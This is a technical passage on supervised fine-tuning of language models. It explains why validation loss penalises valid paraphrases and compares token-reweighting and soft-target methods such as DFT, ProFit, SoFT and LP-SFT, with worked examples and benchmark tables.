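*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that the models began to overfit on validation loss after one epoch of supervised fine-tuning. Further training still improved human ratings and the scores of a reward model, which predicts what people will prefer. OpenAI trained for 16 epochs and chose among the resulting models by reward score.

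Zhou and colleagues saw something similar when they trained LIMA for 15 epochs on 1,000 examples. Perplexity on held-out responses rose while judged quality improved, so they chose a checkpoint by reading its answers to 50 other prompts. It came from between the fifth and tenth epochs, which suggests that repetition helped only up to a point.

Validation loss has the same defect as the training loss, since it scores the model against one wording of each answer. Suppose half the held-out references for a kind of question continue with "because" and half with "since", both correctly. Before further training, the model splits its probability between the two words and makes an error 20% of the time. Afterwards, it concentrates its probability on "because".

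| | "because" | "since" | Error | Average held-out loss | Chance of a correct word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 80% |
| After | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.78 | 97% |

The loss nearly doubles even though errors become much rarer. Each reference with "since" now has a loss of 3.51, because the model assigns high probability to a correct answer in different words. A few such tokens can make up most of the average loss. One reference token with a probability of 0.0001 adds as much loss as 18 tokens with a probability of 0.6.

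Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, and the rise in validation loss correctly reflects that the model no longer matches the writers' choice of words. But the loss would also rise if the model had become confidently wrong. It can therefore show that a model has become too narrow or too sure of itself, but it doesn't show whether the cause is wording or meaning. Scoring several wordings of each reference, or judging answers the model writes itself, gives better evidence about quality.

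In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) measured how misleading a single wording can be. They trained one set of models from scratch on English text and another on a Spanish translation of it, so both had access to the same knowledge. They first tested the models on ARC-Easy, which consists of school science questions, by counting the option each model gave the highest likelihood as its answer. The smallest English model, with one billion parameters, scored 71.6%, and its Spanish counterpart scored 66.3%. When these two models wrote their own answers, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%.

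Janeiro and colleagues then wrote several paraphrases of every option and counted only the most likely version of each. This brought the gap between the two languages below one percentage point on all their benchmarks. They also tried paraphrasing only the correct option, which raised accuracy by about 8 to 14 points depending on model size. Some of that gain is automatic, because the correct option had six chances at a high score and the others had one. Paraphrasing only the wrong options lowered accuracy by a similar amount, so paraphrasing every option is the fairer test. These models had no instruction tuning, so the result concerns likelihood as a measure of knowledge, but the same weakness applies to validation loss after SFT.

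### Repeating a small dataset

If repeated training on one wording damaged answers, a small dataset seen many times should do worse than a large one seen once. Ren, Wang and colleagues compared the two by training Qwen3-14B-Base on long reasoning traces, with one correct response per mathematics problem. Both runs had 640 training steps with 32 examples per step. One used about 2,500 examples for eight epochs, and the other used about 20,000 for one. A third run used all 20,000 for eight epochs, also in 640 steps but with 256 examples per step, which took eight times as much computation.

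| Benchmark | 2,500 examples, 8 epochs | 20,000 examples, 1 epoch | 20,000 examples, 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 (mathematics) | 61.7% | 48.0% | 66.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 51.7% | 45.4% | 55.1% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 59.9% | 46.8% | 63.3% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 63.4% | 59.8% | 68.9% |
| HaluEval (truthfulness) | 72.6% | 75.2% | 72.8% |

With the same amount of computation, repetition gave better results on every benchmark in the table except HaluEval. The advantage held in programming and science, which the training data didn't cover. Using more examples for the same number of epochs improved results further, so repetition did not remove the benefit of variety.

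Performance outside mathematics often fell at first and recovered only with more training. Early on, the models wrote their longest responses and tended to pursue unproductive approaches. Ren, Wang and colleagues therefore suspect that some reports of poor generalisation come from runs that stopped too soon. They saw clear overfitting mainly when they combined 16 epochs with a doubled, constant learning rate. Scores then dropped broadly, including in mathematics.

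This is the reverse of the Sokoban result, where the models followed new names at first and later stopped. The length of the responses probably explains much of the difference. A model can learn a one-word answer almost at once, and further epochs mostly make that word more probable. A trace of several thousand tokens takes longer to learn, and much of it, such as checking a result, is useful elsewhere. Chen and colleagues found the same contrast between bare answers and worked solutions.

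Ren, Wang and colleagues measured average accuracy, which can improve while the range of solutions shrinks. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) shows that scores after SFT can also be a poor guide to performance after RL. With more epochs of SFT, models scored steadily better straight after SFT, while their validation loss rose, eventually sharply. When the same models were then trained with RL, those with higher validation loss gained less, and the best final model was usually not the one that had scored best after SFT.

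After SFT, validation loss was a poor guide to how well these models answered, but a good guide to how much they could still improve through RL. Repeated SFT removes alternative answers, which plausibly limits this improvement because RL can only reward correct answers that the model produces. Overconfidence in wrong answers could have the same effect.

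## Giving unlikely reference tokens less weight

One proposed remedy keeps a single reference per prompt but lets some of its tokens count for less. If $w_t$ is the weight of the reference token at position $t$, the loss becomes

$$L_w(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}).$$

Ordinary SFT gives the loss on every reference token a weight of 1. A weight of 0.3 cuts every change in the logits at that position to 30% of its usual size, including the reduction in the logits of valid alternatives. Most methods that vary these weights give low ones to reference tokens with a low probability under the model.

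Unlikely reference tokens get less weight because a low probability may mean that several words would fit. After "I am", for example, "happy", "glad" and "pleased" share the probability, so none of them can be close to certain. But a low probability may also mean that the model hasn't learned a fact or that the reference contains a mistake, and a weight that depends only on the probability is the same in all three cases.

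### SFT as reinforcement learning

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, arrive at such a weight by rewriting SFT as a kind of reinforcement learning. In RL the model writes a response $y$ and receives a reward $r(x,y)$, and training follows the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big].$$

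SFT doesn't sample responses. It simply moves the parameters along $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$. But the policy gradient gives exactly the same direction if the reward is

$$r_{\mathrm{SFT}}(x, y) = \begin{cases} 1/\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) & \text{if } y \text{ is the reference}, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The expectation multiplies each response's term by that response's probability. For the reference, this cancels the division by its probability. Every other response's term is zero, so only the SFT direction remains. SFT therefore acts like RL with this implicit reward, which is zero for both correct paraphrases and wrong answers.

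Wu and colleagues object to the size of the reward. A reference with a probability of 0.30 earns 3.3, and one with a probability of 0.002 earns 500. They argue that this produces excessively large gradients and makes training overfit to rare exact matches. Their correction, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies the loss by the reference's probability, so that the reward is always 1. The probability of a whole response is too small to work with reliably, so they apply the correction to each token:

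$$L_{\mathrm{DFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{sg}(p_t) \log p_t.$$

Here $p_t$ is the model's probability for the reference token, and $\mathrm{sg}$ (stop-gradient) means that the training program treats the weight as a constant.

The algebra is correct, but the model would write the reference with a reward of 500 only once in 500 tries, so its average contribution is no larger than that of any other reference. The gradient with respect to a logit never exceeds 1, however unlikely the token. DFT mainly changes which tokens have the most influence on training. In ordinary SFT, the push on the reference logit is $1 - p$, which is greatest for the least likely tokens. DFT multiplies this by $p$, so the push becomes $p(1-p)$, which is greatest at $p = 0.5$ and vanishes as $p$ approaches 0 or 1.

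Wu and colleagues tested the method on mathematics by fine-tuning five models on 100,000 worked problems. They averaged accuracy over five benchmarks, sampling 16 answers per question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 21.3% before training, 23.6% after SFT and 37.2% after DFT. Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.0%, 6.3% and 11.0% respectively.

### A threshold in place of a sliding weight

*ProFit*, the paper that raised the complaint about paraphrases, also uses the model's current probability for each reference token, but with a hard cut-off. A token counts in full if its probability exceeds a threshold, and otherwise not at all. Liu and colleagues chose this approach after a pilot with three references per prompt gave mixed results.

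They add a theorem to explain why unlikely tokens are harmful. If the logits can respond independently to changes in the parameters, the gradient from a reference token with probability $p$ has a length of at least a constant times $1-p$. They conclude that unlikely tokens overshadow the rest. The theorem doesn't quite establish that, because it sets a minimum length for each token's gradient but no maximum, so a likely token could still have a longer gradient than an unlikely one.

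Two examples show how the methods differ. In the first, the reference token after "I am" is "glad", which the model gives a probability of 0.30, as before. In the second, a company has moved, and the reference token after "The headquarters are in" is "Denver". The model gives "Denver" 0.002 and the old location, "Boston", nearly all the rest. The table shows how much one step of size 1 raises the reference token's logit. Liu and colleagues use the threshold of 0.1 in several analyses.

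| Method | "glad", at 0.30 | "Denver", at 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.70 | 0.998 |
| DFT | 0.21 | 0.002 |
| ProFit, threshold 0.1 | 0.70 | 0 |

When the reference token is "glad", DFT reduces the penalty on "happy", as its supporters want. The probability of "happy" falls from 0.50 to 0.43 after one step, compared with 0.28 under SFT. ProFit does not reduce the penalty here, because the probability of "glad", 0.30, is above its threshold.

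If "Boston" and "Denver" are the only two words in the vocabulary, SFT needs four steps to make "Denver" the more likely one, and DFT needs about 260. ProFit never does so from this example alone, although other examples might raise the probability of "Denver" above the threshold through shared weights. Learning "Denver" slowly or not at all would be an advantage if the reference were wrong and the company were still in Boston, but the model gives "Denver" the same probability, 0.002, whether the reference is right or wrong.

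### Whether unlikely tokens are replaceable

To support their cut-off, Liu and colleagues compared several answers to the same questions and had Gemini 3 Pro label tokens as core if they carried essential reasoning and trivial if they were interchangeable stylistic choices. They then computed each token's probability under Qwen3-4B-Base. Core tokens clustered at high probabilities, while trivial ones had a long tail of low probabilities. A test of whether the two distributions were the same gave a p-value of $1 \times 10^{-6}$.

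So probability and replaceability are related, at least by Gemini's labels. But a small p-value doesn't show that one predicts the other well. If 10% of 1,500 core tokens and 16% of 1,500 trivial tokens fell below a threshold, a standard comparison of the two rates would also give a p-value of about one in a million. Yet 150 of the 390 tokens below the threshold, or 38%, would be core.

Liu and colleagues also plot the two distributions, and trivial tokens are much denser than core tokens at low probabilities. If each curve is scaled to its own group, as density plots usually are, the plot doesn't show which group makes up most of the unlikely tokens, because that also depends on how many tokens each group contains. In a text with few trivial tokens, most of the unlikely ones could be core. The paper doesn't report what share of the tokens below the threshold a writer could replace without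 changing the answer, which would be the useful figure.

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues found that scores on GPQA-Diamond, the graduate-level science test, slipped as the threshold rose, but stayed above the SFT score. They suspect that the mask was removing rare names and terms. They limit their premise to tasks that rely on logic, such as mathematics, and say that unlikely tokens may add useful variety in creative writing.

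Many replaceable tokens are also too likely to be given less weight. "Happy" with a probability of 0.50 is as replaceable as "pleased" with 0.15, but it is above a threshold of 0.2. When the reference is "happy", training therefore still penalises "pleased" in full.

### ProFit's results

Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 examples for one epoch and averaged accuracy over five benchmarks: three in mathematics, one in science and one in instruction following.

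| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT | ProFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 14.67 | 28.51 | 30.20 | 31.49 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 40.92 | 41.39 | 50.30 | 52.33 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 53.08 | 51.20 | 56.38 | 58.72 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 23.07 | 28.03 | 27.10 | 28.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.07 | 26.70 | 22.38 | 27.04 |

ProFit has the best average in every row, but its margin over SFT is large only for the Qwen models. The margin is 10.9 points for Qwen3-4B-Base, 0.5 for OLMo-2-7B and 0.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. DFT did worse than SFT on the last two.

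More than half of the 10.9 points come from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. SFT cut the model's score there from 82.5% to 55.4%, while ProFit raised it to 87.6%. On the much harder MATH-500, SFT improved the same model from 57.7% to 74.8%. A model that had forgotten basic arithmetic would be unlikely to improve on harder problems, so part of the GSM8K drop may come from how the model presented its answers. Avoiding that drop is useful whatever its cause, but it is weak evidence about paraphrases.

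On a second set of tests, covering common sense, programming, history and chemistry, SFT scored slightly higher than ProFit with Qwen3-4B-Base (70.9% to 70.0%), while ProFit scored higher with the 14-billion-parameter model (80.3% to 77.5%). Liu and colleagues did not measure the probability of correct paraphrases after either kind of training, so their results can't show that ProFit suppresses paraphrases less.

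### When the model already knows the subject

*Beyond Log Likelihood*, which appeared at the ICML conference in 2026, helps to explain why the gains vary so much. It places the usual loss and DFT in one family:

$$f_\alpha(p) = \frac{1 - p^\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

The weight on each token is then $p^\alpha$. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the loss becomes the ordinary NLL. At $\alpha = 1$ the loss is $1 - p$, which has the same gradient as DFT's loss. At $\alpha = 10$ only tokens that are already very likely get much weight.

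The paper compares the losses in the three subjects it used to measure base models' prior knowledge. That knowledge was strong in mathematics, intermediate in medical reasoning and almost absent for text puzzles missing from pretraining data. The puzzles draw words in large letters made of smaller characters. The base models scored very poorly on the seven languages in the table, which include Yoruba and Nepali.

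| Subject | Model | Usual loss | $1 - p$ loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Medical reasoning | Llama-3.1-8B | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Medical reasoning | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 33.6 | 33.8 |
| Questions in seven languages | Llama-3.1-8B | 16.1 | 11.5 |
| Questions in seven languages | Qwen2.5-7B | 16.2 | 13.3 |
| Word-drawing puzzles | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 | 0.0 |
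| Word-drawing puzzles | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.2 | 0.0 |

Llama-3.1-8B was tested in all four subjects, and which loss worked better depended on the subject. Down-weighting unlikely tokens helps where the model already has much of the relevant knowledge, makes little difference in medicine, and fails on the puzzles. The puzzle references consist mostly of tokens like "Denver", and the model learns little about them from the $1-p$ loss. That loss even made Qwen2.5-7B worse. On a measure of how closely the answer resembles the correct word, the model scored 44.9 before training, 82.5 after training with the usual loss and 10.2 after training with the $1-p$ loss.

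A plain threshold did about as well as $1-p$ in mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 38.2% when the NLL included only tokens with a probability of at least 0.2. This threshold is close to ProFit's method, and the result supports that method with different data.

The most relevant comparison for ordinary chat models used about 140,000 general instruction examples and an automated judge. With an adjustment for length, the judge preferred the $1-p$ model's answers to the usual model's 41.0% of the time at 3 billion parameters, 49.6% at 7 billion and 57.5% at 14 billion. This looks like the same pattern, in which larger models have better knowledge to protect. But the learning rate also fell from $5 \times 10^{-5}$ for the smallest model to $1 \times 10^{-6}$ for the largest, so size may not be the only reason for the trend.

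This only partly supports the idea that unlikely tokens are mostly wording, and one result casts doubt on explanations based on "core" tokens. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did better when it trained on just the 10% of tokens with the highest initial probabilities than when it trained on all of them. The model already assigned high probability to most of the training tokens, so the top tenth were probably close to certain. It could learn almost nothing from these tokens, so most of the gain must have come from avoiding harmful updates or from making its predictions sharper.

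### Fewer alternatives in the long run

Sharper predictions can both help and hurt valid paraphrases. Over many references, the usual loss settles at the writers' frequencies because opposing updates cancel there. With unequal weights, the updates no longer cancel at those frequencies. In the earlier example, writers continue "Ice floats" with "because" 80% of the time, "since" 15% and "as" 5%, while the pretrained model gives these words probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. If training includes enough references in this exact context, we can solve for the probabilities at which each method settles.

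| Training method | because | since | as |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| ProFit, threshold 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0 |
| DFT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| DFT's rule with weights from the pretrained model | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

References with "because" are more numerous, and DFT also gives each one a larger weight. DFT's average loss is one minus the chance that a word drawn from the model matches one drawn from the writers. This loss is lowest when the model always uses the most common word, so it is not a proper scoring rule. ProFit ignores every reference with "as", since the word's probability of 0.10 doesn't exceed the threshold. The other references then push that probability toward zero.

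With only one reference per context, as is normal in SFT, the loss is lowest when the reference token has all the probability, whatever positive weight that token is given. A small weight only slows training towards that outcome. In the earlier example, "happy" is therefore penalised less only at first, because each step that makes "glad" more likely also increases the weight on "glad".

In *PriFT*, Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) observed this feedback in a model trained with DFT on medical questions. They sorted tokens from 64 held-out examples into five groups by initial probability and followed each group through training. The tokens that were likely at the start quickly became almost certain, while the probabilities of the least likely fell toward zero. To remedy this, they take each token's weight from a frozen copy of the pretrained model, which gives the last row of the table.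 This method keeps all three words, though with less variety than the writers show.

They tested the change on 100,000 mathematics problems, again with 16 samples per question. Pass@16 is the share of questions the model answered correctly at least once in 16 samples.

| Training method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, pass@16 | Qwen3-8B-Base, average accuracy | Qwen3-8B-Base, pass@16 |
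|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0 | 64.1 | 29.9 | 66.4 |
| SFT | 23.5 | 55.5 | 23.2 | 55.0 |
| DFT | 35.9 | 53.9 | 36.4 | 57.4 |
| DFT's rule, frozen weights | 39.7 | 68.6 | 36.7 | 63.8 |

DFT raised average accuracy by more than 12 points over SFT on both models, but its pass@16 remained well below that of the model before fine-tuning. Freezing the token weights closed much or all of that gap. The frozen weights have to come from the model before any fine-tuning. Weights from a copy trained on only 2,000 examples worked noticeably worse.

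The narrowing also affects later training. After a further round of RL, Qwen3-8B-Base reached a pass@16 of 70.2% when RL started from either the SFT model or the model with frozen weights, but only 59.4% when it started from the DFT model. These figures reflect differences in the routes to an answer and in the answers themselves, so they don't isolate wording. Still, a method that preserved alternatives should not have done worse than SFT here.

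Part of DFT's advantage in average accuracy may come from the narrowing. Wu and colleagues sampled answers directly from the model's probabilities, which lowers the score of a model that spreads probability across more tokens. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *InfoSFT*, also tested models by always taking the most probable token, which removes that disadvantage. On MATH-500, SFT then beat DFT by 61.6% to 59.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and by 24.0% to 15.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. DFT still led by 65.4% to 53.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so sampling can't explain all of its advantage.

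### Telling new knowledge from conflict

Sabbaghi and colleagues accept that very unlikely tokens can be harmful but argue that DFT suppresses what a model most needs to learn. They ask how far one reference should move the model. If a share $p^*$ of expert writers would use the reference token at a given point and the model gives it a probability of $q$, the best step moves $q$ to $p^*$. The required change is the log-odds of $p^*$ minus those of $q$, where the log-odds of $q$ are $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$.

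This is the standard of matching what writers do, in the form of a rule for single tokens. Unfortunately, one reference doesn't reveal $p^*$. Sabbaghi and colleagues replace it with a constant, 0.93, which is close to the average probability that models gave to the tokens of their own correct answers. Their weight is

$$w(q) = q\left[\ln\frac{0.93}{0.07} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}\right]_+,$$

where the plus sign means that negative values become zero. The weight is highest at a probability of about 0.57 and is zero above 0.93. "Denver" gets about 0.018, roughly nine times its weight in DFT, and "glad" gets 1.03.

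The constant removes most of the protection that the ideal rule would give paraphrases. If 30% of writers say "glad" and the model already gives it a probability of 0.30, the ideal step is zero. InfoSFT gives the word nearly 80% of the maximum weight, because it uses 93% as the share of writers who would choose almost any reference token.

InfoSFT did better than SFT and DFT in mathematics on all three models that Sabbaghi and colleagues tried, including when they counted success over eight samples, but it did not solve the problem of unfamiliar material. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on long reasoning traces in an unfamiliar format, with special markers around the reasoning. On problems from the AMC, a mathematics competition, the model scored 43.7% before training, 52.4% after two epochs of SFT, 47.5% after InfoSFT and 38.1% after DFT. One epoch of SFT followed by one of InfoSFT gave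 50.9%, and this combination scored highest on the harder AIME problems. This suggests using the usual loss first to introduce the format, then a reweighted loss once the tokens are no longer so unlikely.

Entropy-adaptive fine-tuning (EAFT), as Wang, Salzmann and colleagues describe it, instead weights each reference token by the entropy of the model's whole prediction, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. When the model is nearly certain of "Boston", the entropy is close to zero and "Denver" gets a weight of about 0.01. If the model spread its probability evenly over 500 cities, "Denver" would still have a probability of only 0.002, but its weight would be close to 1. EAFT can therefore teach a new fact where the model is uncertain, while giving little weight to one that contradicts a confident prediction.

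However, entropy is high where several wordings are possible, so weighting by entropy keeps most of the penalty on valid paraphrases. In the four-word example, "glad" gets a weight of 0.82, so "happy" and "pleased" still receive most of the usual penalty. Wang, Liu and colleagues raise a related objection in *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence*, that unlikely tokens can still dominate EAFT's updates. Their method varies the exponent $\alpha$ by position, so that the loss resembles the NLL when the prediction is spread out and $1-p$ when it is concentrated. This also keeps the penalty high where many wordings are possible.

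Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, trained the same three models with several of these methods. The table gives average scores on five mathematics benchmarks and three programming benchmarks, with the models trained separately for each subject.

| Subject and model | SFT | DFT | ProFit | EAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.5 | 32.8 | 26.9 | 14.4 |
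| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.9 | 37.5 | 34.4 | 22.7 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B-Base | 20.0 | 34.7 | 32.7 | 19.8 |
| Programming, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 30.2 | 32.8 | 33.3 | 31.1 |
| Programming, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43.2 | 42.2 | 42.2 | 41.5 |
| Programming, Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.7 | 40.0 | 44.2 | 42.1 |

In mathematics, DFT and ProFit give large, consistent gains, but EAFT is no better than SFT. In programming, SFT beat all three methods on the two larger models. *Beyond Log Likelihood* found a programming gain from $1-p$, but it used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model built for code. Much of the published support for reweighting thus comes from Qwen models and mathematics, and it would be rash to expect the same gains elsewhere.

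### The direction of the push

Li, He and colleagues also prove a simple limit on every method of this form. With the weight held fixed, one step changes the logits at a position in proportion to

$$w_t\,(e_r - p),$$

where $e_r$ is the one-hot target and $p$ the vector of predicted probabilities. If $w_t$ is positive, the reference logit rises and every other logit falls. If it is zero, nothing changes. No nonnegative weight can turn the push against an alternative into a push in its favour. As they point out, this covers only the direct effect at one position, and shared weights can still make a paraphrase more likely by way of other examples.

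Their own method, SCALE, runs ordinary SFT first, then learns to weaken, reverse or amplify parts of the resulting update. It can therefore undo changes that a nonnegative weight could only have reduced. But it learns these adjustments by making the model's predictions more certain, which doesn't specifically favour restoring paraphrases that SFT made less likely.

DFT gives each position only one weight, so it scales down the changes to all the alternatives' logits by the same factor. In the "I am" example, it lowers the logits of "happy", "pleased" and "sad" by 0.15, 0.045 and 0.015, each 30% of the SFT change. "Happy" starts out 10 times as likely as "sad", and one step reduces that ratio to 8.7 with DFT and 6.4 with SFT. DFT therefore preserves more of the correct word's advantage over the wrong one, but no choice of weight could lower the probability of "sad" while keeping the probabilities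 of "happy" and "pleased" unchanged.

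## Spreading the target over plausible alternatives

A smaller weight weakens the push against "happy" but can't reverse it, because the target still gives every alternative a probability of zero. Other remedies change the target so that it spreads probability over several words.

### Probability minus target

Let $Q$ be any target distribution. Its probabilities add up to one, so the cross-entropy at one position is

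$$\ell_Q = -\sum_u Q(u) \log p(u) = -\sum_u Q(u)\, z_u + \log \sum_u e^{z_u}.$$

The derivative of the first term with respect to $z_v$ is $-Q(v)$, and that of the second is $p(v)$, as before. Therefore

$$\frac{\partial \ell_Q}{\partial z_v} = p(v) - Q(v).$$

Training raises a token's logit if the target gives it a higher probability than the model does, lowers it if the target gives it a lower one, and leaves it unchanged if the two are equal. A one-hot target gives every alternative zero probability, so training can only lower the alternatives' logits.

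The table shows this for the word after "I am", where the reference is "glad". The numbers in brackets are the logit changes after one step of size 1.

| Word | Model | One-hot target | Label smoothing of 0.1 | Hand-made target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| happy | 0.50 | 0 (−0.50) | 0.025 (−0.475) | 0.30 (−0.20) |
| glad (reference) | 0.30 | 1 (+0.70) | 0.925 (+0.625) | 0.50 (+0.20) |
| pleased | 0.15 | 0 (−0.15) | 0.025 (−0.125) | 0.20 (+0.05) |
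| sad | 0.05 | 0 (−0.05) | 0.025 (−0.025) | 0 (−0.05) |

Label smoothing takes 0.1 of the target probability and divides it evenly among all four words. The gradient on "happy" is still 0.475, nearly as large as in SFT, and the wrong word gets the same share of the target as the synonyms. The hand-made target raises "pleased", lowers "sad" as fast as SFT does, and lowers "happy" only until its probability reaches 0.30. Nobody can write such targets by hand for millions of positions, so the results depend on who or what supplies the alternatives.

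### Two choices in every target

Xie and colleagues describe most variants of SFT with one formula:

$$Q = \gamma\, \delta_r + (1 - \gamma)\, \tilde{\pi}.$$

Here $\delta_r$ is the one-hot target, $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures trust in the reference token, and $\tilde{\pi}$ is the distribution that receives the remaining probability. The designer has to choose both $\gamma$ and $\tilde{\pi}$.

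| Method | Trust in the reference, $\gamma$ | Where the rest goes |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1 | Nothing remains |
| Reweighting, such as DFT and ProFit | The token's weight | The model's own current prediction |
| Label smoothing of strength $\epsilon$ | $1 - \epsilon$ | All tokens equally |
| SFT with a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$ | $1/(1+\lambda)$ | The pretrained model's prediction |
| Distillation | A constant, often 0 | Another model's prediction |

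The entry for reweighting looks odd, since those methods seem to keep the one-hot target. But with a weight of $w$ and the current prediction $p$ as the source of alternatives, the gradient is

$$p - \big[w\,\delta_r + (1-w)\,p\big] = w\,(p - \delta_r),$$

which is exactly the reweighted SFT gradient. For "glad", DFT has a target of 0.35 for "happy", 0.51 for "glad", 0.105 for "pleased" and 0.035 for "sad". That looks generous to the synonyms, but the training program computes a new target from the new prediction after every step. The target moves away as the model approaches it, and repeated steps still end with all the probability on "glad". A soft target protects alternatives in the long run only if something outside the current prediction holds it in place.

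### A uniform distribution

Label smoothing takes less compute than the other ways of spreading the target because it needs no second model. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* introduced it for image classifiers. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) gives an equivalent form in which the loss is ordinary cross-entropy plus $\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)$ times the KL divergence from a uniform distribution to the model.

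Label smoothing looks better in the four-word example than it does with a real vocabulary. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so smoothing of 0.1 gives each token other than the reference a target probability of less than a millionth. "Happy" gets the same share as a fragment of computer code. A model that matched this target would also pick a random token about one time in ten.

This is compatible with the better calibration that Huang and colleagues measured, because smoothing limits a model's confidence without needing information about which alternatives are good. But they found it ineffective for calibration in models with a large vocabulary and small internal vectors, which already don't easily become overconfident. They also wrote custom GPU code so that smoothing would take less time and memory.

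### The pretrained model

A pretrained model already gives "happy" a higher probability than "sad", so a natural remedy is to penalise the fine-tuned model for moving away from the pretrained predictions. The loss becomes the NLL plus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from the pretrained model's prediction to the current one. With $\lambda = 1$, the target is halfway between the one-hot and pretrained distributions: 0.25 for "happy", 0.65 for "glad", 0.075 for "pleased" and 0.025 for "sad".

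At the first step, the penalty has no effect because the model is still identical to the pretrained one, so "happy" becomes less likely relative to "sad", as in SFT. The penalty grows as the model moves away from the pretrained one, and training converges to a point where "happy" is again ten times as likely as "sad".

The same mechanism preserves mistakes. In the example of the company that moved from Boston to Denver, a penalty with $\lambda = 1$ leaves the outdated "Boston" with a target of almost 0.5, however many times the model trains on the correct reference.

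Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested such penalties on news from after the models' training data ended. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned about as much with $\lambda = 0.1$ as with plain SFT, but substantially less with 0.3 or more. In the toy example, "Denver" would still have a target probability of about 0.77 at $\lambda = 0.3$, so the penalty hinders real training more than this single-position calculation suggests.

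In *SoFT*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) set the strength separately for each token. Their target is the distribution closest to the pretrained model's prediction, subject to the reference token having a probability of at least $\tau$. If the prediction already meets this minimum, it becomes the target unchanged. Otherwise the reference token gets exactly $\tau$, and the probabilities of all other tokens shrink by the same factor. With $\tau = 0.6$ and "glad" as the reference token, the target after "I am" is 0.29 for "happy", 0.60 for "glad", 0.09 for "pleased" and 0.03 for "sad".

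Each response has its own floor, which the training program sets so that the targets close a fixed share of the total gap between the pretrained probabilities and 1. Jing and colleagues tuned this share for each subject on validation data, and it ranged from 0.15 to 0.80.

They trained two models on 36,000 responses from larger models, covering mathematics, code, science and general questions, and a third on 8,252 records of agents using tools. The table gives the geometric mean of scores on eight benchmarks, where a task counts as solved if any of four attempts succeeds.

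| Setting | Before training | SFT | DFT | SoFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 50.8 | 53.5 | 49.4 | 54.2 |
| Reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B | 62.9 | 59.5 | 63.2 | 65.9 |
| Agent tasks, Qwen3-8B | 30.1 | 31.6 | 30.2 | 36.9 |

SoFT had the best mean score each time, while its predictions moved only about a tenth as far from the pretrained model's as SFT's did. It also learned little of the references' wording. On held-out reasoning responses, SoFT raised the smallest model's probabilities for the reference tokens 7% of the way to 1, while DFT raised them 41% of the way but scored lower.

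Much of SoFT's gain on agent tasks came from simulated customer service, where it raised success on unfamiliar domains from 20.7% to 48.3%, compared with 32.0% for SFT. But staying close to the pretrained model is a poor strategy when that model lacks the skill, as it did on computer terminal tasks. SoFT raised success on those only from 7.3% to 9.3%, while SFT raised it to 16.0%.

In *LP-SFT*, Wang and colleagues try to avoid this conflict by preserving only the proportions among the alternatives. They keep the full NLL on the reference token, then take the pretrained model's ten most likely tokens, remove the reference if it is among them, and rescale the rest to sum to one. A KL penalty discourages the current model's proportions from drifting away from these. After "I am", the pretrained proportions are 0.71 for "happy", 0.21 for "pleased" and 0.07 for "sad". One SFT step changes them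 to 0.63, 0.27 and 0.10, and the penalty then raises the proportion for "happy" and lowers the other two.

The penalty doesn't affect the logit of "glad", which can still rise as in SFT. If training continued forever, the probability of "glad" would approach 1 and that of "happy" would approach 0, though "happy" would remain more likely than "sad". Real runs stop long before that. Wang and colleagues found that only 0.8% to 1.8% of plausible alternatives fell below a probability of 0.001 with LP-SFT, compared with up to 13.3% with ordinary SFT and about 70% with DFT. They run the pretrained model once over the training data and store its top predictions, so they don't need to keep a second model in memory during training.

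### A stronger teacher

A better model can correct the pretrained one's mistakes. Distillation trains a student to match such a teacher's predictions, sometimes mixed with the one-hot target in fixed proportions. Xie and colleagues propose Target-SFT, which varies the mixture with the student's own confidence. At each position it takes these steps:

1. It sets the trust $\gamma$ to the student's current probability for the reference token.
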